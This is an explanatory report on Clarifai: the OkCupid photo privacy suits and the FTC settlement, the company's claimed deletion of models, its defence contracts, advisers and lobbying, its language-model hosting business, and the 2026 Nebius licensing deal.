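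Stein still faced the objection that an Illinois law doesn't apply to things done in other states. Clarifai had raised it in Chicago, but Judge Ellis had not needed to decide it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google faced similar suits over Diversity in Faces, a collection of photos assembled by IBM, and all three won without a trial, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. In the Microsoft and Amazon cases, the judge found that too little of the relevant conduct had taken place in Illinois. Stein's facts were somewhat stronger, because those companies had used a collection that IBM offered to researchers, whereas Zeiler asked for private photos himself.

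### The FTC's case against OkCupid

The Times article also prompted the FTC's investigation. In March 2020 the agency demanded documents from Match, according to the law firm Norris McLaughlin. Match produced some, but the FTC said the company withheld "nearly every responsive internal communication", mostly by claiming legal privilege. The FTC took Match to court in 2022, as Biometric Update's *A biometric data privacy win in court* reported. A year later a magistrate judge found that Match had not shown any improper motive behind the agency's demand, according to Law360's *Match Group’s Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (2023). The FTC eventually won the dispute over the documents, and on 30 March 2026 it sued OkCupid's operating company and an affiliate, Match Group Americas.

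The FTC alleged that OkCupid had deceived its users. OkCupid's privacy policy said that it shared personal information only with service providers, business partners and related companies, or where the law required it. It promised to tell users if it shared their information with anyone else and to let them opt out. The FTC said that Clarifai was in none of these categories and that OkCupid never told its users about the transfer. OkCupid's best defence might have been to call Clarifai a business partner, but its spokeswoman had weakened that defence in 2019 when she distanced the company from the scandal by telling the Times that it "did not enter into any commercial agreement" with Clarifai.

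The agency also alleged that OkCupid and Match hid the transfer for years. When worried users asked about Clarifai, OkCupid told them that any suggestion it had released their information was false.

The companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids them from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete OkCupid users' personal information, or what their privacy controls do. They must report on their compliance after one year. For ten years they must create certain records, such as users' privacy complaints, and keep each for five years. The FTC called the ban permanent in its announcement, but the order expires after 20 years. It takes effect when a judge signs it, and in April 2026 the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group Americas, LLC* still listed the case as pending.

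These are weak terms. The order bans lying about sharing photos, but it doesn't ban sharing them. It doesn't require OkCupid to tell the people whose photos Clarifai received, or to try to get the photos back. It also imposes no fine, because the FTC can't impose one for a first offence of this type, as PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains. The agency used to recover money for consumers under the provision it invoked here, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2021.

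The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of any wrongdoing. A likely reason is that a deception case depends on a false statement to consumers, and Clarifai had promised OkCupid's users nothing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* gives a different reason, that Clarifai received the data through a request rather than initiating the transfer, but the request started the transfer.

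That choice of defendants also limited what the settlement could achieve. In 2021 the FTC proposed an order requiring Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition technology it had built with its users' pictures, according to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021). Everalbum had both misled the users and built the technology. In the OkCupid case, Clarifai had the models, but the settlement order did not bind it.

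### What Clarifai deleted

Clarifai deleted the data anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026, eight days after the agency filed its case, according to Reuters, which saw the document. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had given none of the data to third parties. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman called the matter "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats".

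By then Clarifai had held the photos for more than eleven years. Deleting them stops the company from training anything new on them and removes the risk that somebody will steal them from its servers. It can't reverse the searches and classifications that customers have already run, or take back whatever the company earned from them. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

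The deletion may also have missed models derived indirectly from the photos. Developers often start a new model from the weights of an old one, as Zeiler and Fergus did in 2013. A later Clarifai model could contain weights learned from OkCupid faces even if nobody trained that model on the photos. Engineers can also use one model to label the training images for another. Clarifai has not said whether it counts models made in either way as "trained on the data".

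Clarifai's assurance about third parties covered the data but not the models, which leaves another gap. Customers can run Clarifai's software on their own machines, according to Biometric Update's *Clarifai*. If any customer has a copy of an affected model, that copy could remain after Clarifai deletes its own.

No outside body has publicly verified the deletion. The evidence is Clarifai's own certificate to the FTC and its statement to Trahan's office. The settlement allows the FTC to demand documents and testimony from OkCupid and Match to check their compliance, but gives it no such power over Clarifai. An auditor could search Clarifai's servers and backups for the photos, and use its training records to trace which models had used them. Without those records, it would be very hard to show that no model derived from the photos is still running.

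## What became of Clarifai's defence work, lobbying and AI platform?

In 2018, during the dispute over Maven, Clarifai opened a government-only subsidiary in Washington, D.C., called Neural Net One. According to Bloomberg, it planned to pursue defence and intelligence contracts, along with work in disaster relief, border security and environmental monitoring. It had 11 staff, more than a tenth of Clarifai's workforce. Clarifai was already expanding in this market when Amy Liu made the Maven work public in June 2018, having hired the subsidiary's head, Sean Alger, a month earlier.

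Zeiler said that staffing issues were one reason to let the subsidiary operate autonomously. Presumably an engineer who disliked military work could then stay on the commercial side. But if Maven used the same technology as everyone else, as Zeiler claimed, that engineer's work would still reach the Pentagon.

An analyst at Bloomberg Government counted more than two dozen open federal solicitations that mentioned computer vision or image processing, mostly from the Defense Department. Matt Murphy, an investor on Clarifai's board, approved of the new focus "from a patriotic standpoint". Zeiler and Alger wouldn't predict how much of Clarifai's business might eventually come from government.

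Alger expected Google's withdrawal from Maven to help Clarifai, and it may have. The Maven payments Poulson found began in August 2019, after Google announced it would leave. But there's no evidence that Clarifai took over Google's tasks.

### Contracts after Maven

Clarifai's other known defence contracts are much smaller, and most are for research.

| Date | Agency | Task | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
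| March 2020 | Air Force (AFWERX, its innovation office) | Predicting when aircraft need maintenance | – |
| April 2021 | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Estimating a camera's tilt from a photo | – |
| April 2022 | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Narrowing down where a photo was taken | – |
| April 2025 | Air Force Research Laboratory | Labelling objects in full-motion video | – |
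| March 2026 | Air Force Research Laboratory | Helping analysts interpret imagery | $1,249,676 |

The maintenance award that Clarifai announced in 2020 came from Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme that reserves research money for small companies. The programme's first phase funds feasibility tests, and the second funds a working version. First-phase awards are small, so Clarifai's is better evidence of its wish to find Air Force customers than of its income.

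The two contracts with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) are the best documented, because Inknowvation's *Region Reduction* reproduces Clarifai's proposals. The agency wanted help working out where ground-level photos were taken. For the first phase, from April 2021 to February 2022, Clarifai proposed to estimate the camera's pitch (tilt up or down) and roll (tilt sideways). An existing Clarifai network would turn the photo into a list of numbers. A second network would predict the two angles, and the uncertainty in each, from those numbers and possibly the output of a filter that finds the horizon. An analyst who knows the tilt can compare the hills on the skyline with terrain maps.

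The second phase ran from April 2022 to July 2023 and focused on "region reduction", or ruling out places where the photo can't have come from. Clarifai proposed combining several models, because training one network to name the region directly would take enormous amounts of labelled data for every region of interest. Some models would classify the type of scene and the natural environment, using categories from Places365, an MIT research project. There are too many landmarks to give each its own category, so for those the software would search a reference collection for similar images. Hand-written rules would then combine the clues into a smaller search area with a confidence level, and an analyst would take over.

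The confidence matters a lot in a system like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model classifies the landscape in a photo as a type of scrubland covering 10% of the world's land, and another identifies an alphabet used on 10% of it. If the two clues are unrelated, they cut the search to 1% of the land. But if each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. An analyst who trusted them completely would search the wrong area in nearly one case in five.

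Clarifai also wrote that it could adapt the system to new features of interest, such as hurricane damage and weapons.

The Air Force Research Laboratory contract that Clarifai (2025) announced in April is the closest to Maven. It is for automatically identifying and labelling objects in full-motion video so that analysts have less to watch, which is the job the Pentagon gave Maven in 2017. Clarifai's partner, the Texas Defense Innovation Forum, was to help move the research into military use. Clarifai didn't give the contract's value or any accuracy figures.

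Clarifai's advertising for this kind of work was more ambitious. Clarifai's *ISR Edge AI* (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) offered to speed up video review 100 times and to "reduce human oversight and potential errors". An analyst who watches only the 1% of footage that the software flags will finish 100 times sooner, even if the software missed something important in the rest. Reducing oversight probably just means fewer hours of watching, though less checking by analysts could easily add errors. Clarifai's *Full Motion Video Analysis* also suggested using the software for border security and to reveal "suspicious behavior", a much vaguer category than trucks.

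The March 2026 award is the only one in the table with a known value. According to HigherGov's *FA864926P0013* (2026), it is a second-phase small-business contract that runs until 6 December 2027 and should occupy about three full-time people. HigherGov lists 655 bids, but these were probably for the whole funding topic rather than Clarifai's task.

Sweetspot's *CLARIFAI, INC*, a tally of federal spending data, lists six contracts that Clarifai held directly, totalling $2,387,229. Five were with the Air Force, for $2,246,301, and one was with Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon support office, for $140,928. The tally leaves out the NGA contracts. It also lists no active awards, so it probably predates the March 2026 contract, which would bring the total to about $3.6 million. Clarifai received seven times as much, $25.2 million, from its Maven subcontracts in under two years.

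Even these totals are uncertain. Sweetspot lists only $10,618,334 in subcontracts, less than half of what Poulson found for Maven alone. One possible reason is that Poulson included Clarifai's government subsidiary, while Sweetspot covers a single registered company. Another is that the government has since deleted the public record of one of the Maven contracts. Clarifai may also have had classified work that doesn't appear in public data. From what is known, though, Maven was by far Clarifai's largest defence business, and its later defence work did not come close to replacing it.

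### Permission to sell

Several of Clarifai's defence announcements involved no government payment. Clarifai (2024) reported that it had become "Awardable" on Tradewinds, an online marketplace where the Pentagon looks for AI products. Assessors had approved Clarifai's offer, so a military buyer could now award it a contract more quickly, but the status doesn't mean that any buyer did. Similarly, DLT, which resells software to government, lists Clarifai's platform in its catalogue, with face recognition among the possible uses. The listing makes a purchase easier but doesn't show that one took place.

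Clarifai also signed a cooperative research agreement on large-scale data labelling with the Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate (Clarifai, 2021). Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and data with a company but can't pay it. Access to the Army's images and experts may have been worth more to Clarifai than a small contract, since military training data is hard to get.

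Clarifai (2024) announced a partnership with Crimson Phoenix, a data company that had won a research contract for the Army's Autonomous Combat Casualty Care Initiative. Crimson Phoenix would use Clarifai's platform to label medical data. Clarifai may have earned money as a supplier, but it did not hold the Army contract.

### Advisers and lobbyists

Clarifai recruited people who knew how the Pentagon buys technology. By May 2021 its Public Sector Advisory Council had three members: Lieutenant General Robert Ashley and Major General Barbara Fast, both retired from the Army, and Jacqueline Tame (Clarifai, 2021). Clarifai introduced Tame as a former acting deputy director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. She had also advised the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security and worked for the House intelligence committee, according to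 Clarifai's *Welcomes Jacqueline Tame to Public Sector Advisory Team*.

Defence contractors often hire former officials, and there's no sign that these three did anything improper. They could tell a small company which offices had money and what those offices needed. It's unclear whether they brought in any business, since the only known new contracts from the following year are the NGA ones, and the first of those began before Tame's appointment.

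Clarifai also used a lobbying firm, Revere Federal Strategies, whose registration took effect on 14 February 2022. Revere's chief executive, Eric Snelgrove, had worked for the House Armed Services Committee, where he helped oversee more than $50 billion in defence programmes, according to *Eric Snelgrove*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists. He had also been an Air Force intelligence officer.

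The registration describes Clarifai's business only as "artificial intelligence". It doesn't show what Clarifai paid, which bills Revere worked on or whom it contacted, details that lobbying firms give in their quarterly reports. In a quarterly report for another AI company, Modern Intelligence, Revere Federal Strategies (2024) disclosed earning $10,000 and lobbying the House and Senate on the annual defence spending and defence policy bills. Clarifai may well have wanted help with the same two bills, but that's a guess.

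Revere can't have contributed much to Clarifai's success in Maven, because it registered more than four years after Clarifai joined the programme and almost a year after the last payment Poulson counted.

There is little record of Clarifai's policy positions apart from Zeiler's 2019 remarks on autonomous weapons and face recognition. In December 2021 GovCon Wire, a trade news site, reported his view that government agencies could benefit from a scalable, ready-made AI platform, which is closer to marketing than to a policy position. Neither he nor the company seems to have taken a public position on any particular bill.

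### From labelling images to running language models

In 2013 Clarifai's advantage was that Zeiler could train a better image network than anyone else. By 2025 much larger companies were training the leading models, and some released the weights for anyone to download. Clarifai increasingly made its money from inference, running models that other people had trained. It had already been running its customers' own image models for years.

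A typical example is its deal with Arcee AI, an American laboratory that trains language models. Clarifai became the main launch host for two of Arcee's models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini (Clarifai, 2025). Arcee didn't need to set up its own servers, and developers could use the models through Clarifai straight away.

Clarifai sold this service as "compute orchestration", software that assigns AI models to processors across clouds, private servers and isolated networks. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai’s compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026) describes it as a single portal for managing both the servers a company owns and the ones it rents.

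Customers' programs send questions to the language models Clarifai hosts in the same format that OpenAI uses, so a developer who already uses OpenAI's models has to change little more than the address and the access key. The orchestration software checks which machines have the right model loaded and how busy they are, then sends the request to one of them. The model processes the whole question, then produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The server sends each token back as it appears.

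Most of the savings come from keeping the processors busy. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 30 gigabytes of weights and the processor reads 3,000 gigabytes per second. Each reading takes a hundredth of a second, so one user gets at most 100 tokens per second. But if the server handles 20 requests together, which engineers call "batching", a single reading can produce the next token for all 20. Each user still gets nearly 100 tokens per second, and the processor produces almost 2,000.

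Clarifai offered other ways to cut costs:

- Autoscaling starts more copies of a model when requests pile up, and shuts them down when demand falls.
- GPU fractioning splits one graphics processor between several small models, none of which would keep it busy alone.
- Spot-aware scheduling uses spare cloud capacity, which is cheap because the cloud company can take it back at short notice.

The choice of model also helps. Trinity Mini uses only about 3 billion of its 26 billion weights for each token, so it needs far less computation than a model of the same size that uses all of them.

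### Isolated military networks

Clarifai said in its 2025 Air Force announcement that its orchestration software could also run on SIPR and JWICS, the Pentagon's networks for secret and top-secret information. Both are "air-gapped", or cut off from the public internet. An analyst on JWICS can't send a question to a model in a company's ordinary data centre, so the model and the software that runs it have to be inside the network. Models with downloadable weights suit this well, because the military can copy them in and run them without contacting the developer.

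Operators of an isolated network can't rent extra processors, so Clarifai's features for using spare commercial capacity don't help them. Its features for sharing the processors they already have are more useful. The same machines might run a vehicle detector on drone video in the morning and a language model that summarises reports in the afternoon.

For GEOINT 2025, a conference on geospatial intelligence, Clarifai (2025) promised that customers could manage models on classified networks, in the cloud and at the "edge" (on processors near the sensor, such as in a vehicle) through "a single control plane". One program can't simply send commands across an air gap, so operators presumably install the same software in each place and use it the same way. Someone still has to carry updates into the classified network and get them approved.

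Isolated networks also make it harder to answer Liz O'Sullivan's question of how a company could know what the military did with its software. Clarifai can at least see who sends requests and how many when it hosts a model itself, but on a classified network it sees only what the military chooses to share.

### What the speed and cost figures measured

On the same page, Clarifai advertised test results for GPT-OSS-120B, a language model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. The results came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models and the companies that host them. They listed a speed of 544 tokens per second, 3.6 seconds to the first part of the answer, and a price of $0.16 per million tokens.

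At that speed, which an outside firm measured, a 500-token answer (roughly a page of text) would take only about 4.5 seconds, including 3.6 seconds of waiting and 0.9 seconds of output. The low advertised price for a million tokens would cover 2,000 such answers, excluding the cost of the questions.

The figures measure how well Clarifai ran someone else's model. They don't measure the quality of the answers, which should be about the same wherever the model runs. They also don't show how quickly Clarifai's software would run on the older or scarcer processors of a military network, or how well it analyses video. The price is what Clarifai charged, which may not have covered its costs.

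### The Nebius deal

On 12 May 2026 Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, announced that Zeiler and Clarifai's core engineering and research team were joining it. Zeiler became its senior vice president of research, with a team working on topics such as AI agents and long-term memory, and other Clarifai engineers joined its infrastructure teams (Nebius, 2026). Nebius wanted the new hires for Token Factory, its service for running customers' models. A month earlier it had spent $643 million on Eigen AI, according to SiliconANGLE. Eigen's software makes models more efficient, and Clarifai's manages the machines they run on.

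Nebius agreed to buy Clarifai's patents on inference, compute orchestration and related technologies, and to license its software, but did not buy the whole company. The licence is perpetual but non-exclusive, so Clarifai can keep using the software and license it to others. The companies did not disclose the price.

The licence excludes Clarifai's older computer vision models, as well as all intellectual property, products, services and commercial arrangements connected with its US government and defence programmes. Nebius gave no reason for either exclusion. It may have had no use for the older models, and some of them could also have been a legal risk. Less than a month earlier, Clarifai had told Representative Trahan's office that it had deleted the models trained on OkCupid photos.

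Foreign ownership is a likely reason for what happened to the defence programmes. The United States restricts foreign control of companies that do classified work, and Nebius is Dutch. Until 2024 it was the parent company of Yandex, the Russian search engine. Taking over Clarifai's classified work would probably have required a long security review, and that business was small compared with what Nebius was spending on inference.

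It is not public who runs those programmes now. The Air Force signed its latest contract with Clarifai on 5 March 2026, about ten weeks before the deal, and the work has more than a year left. Clarifai could have kept a small government team for it, as the contract needs only about three people. It could also look for another contractor to take over the work, but the government would have to approve the transfer. Clarifai's public-sector staff in 2025 included Jonathan Padgett, who led sales, and Mark Lowell, a researcher who had worked for the Defense Department. Nebius named only Zeiler among the people it hired, so it's unclear whether either stayed.
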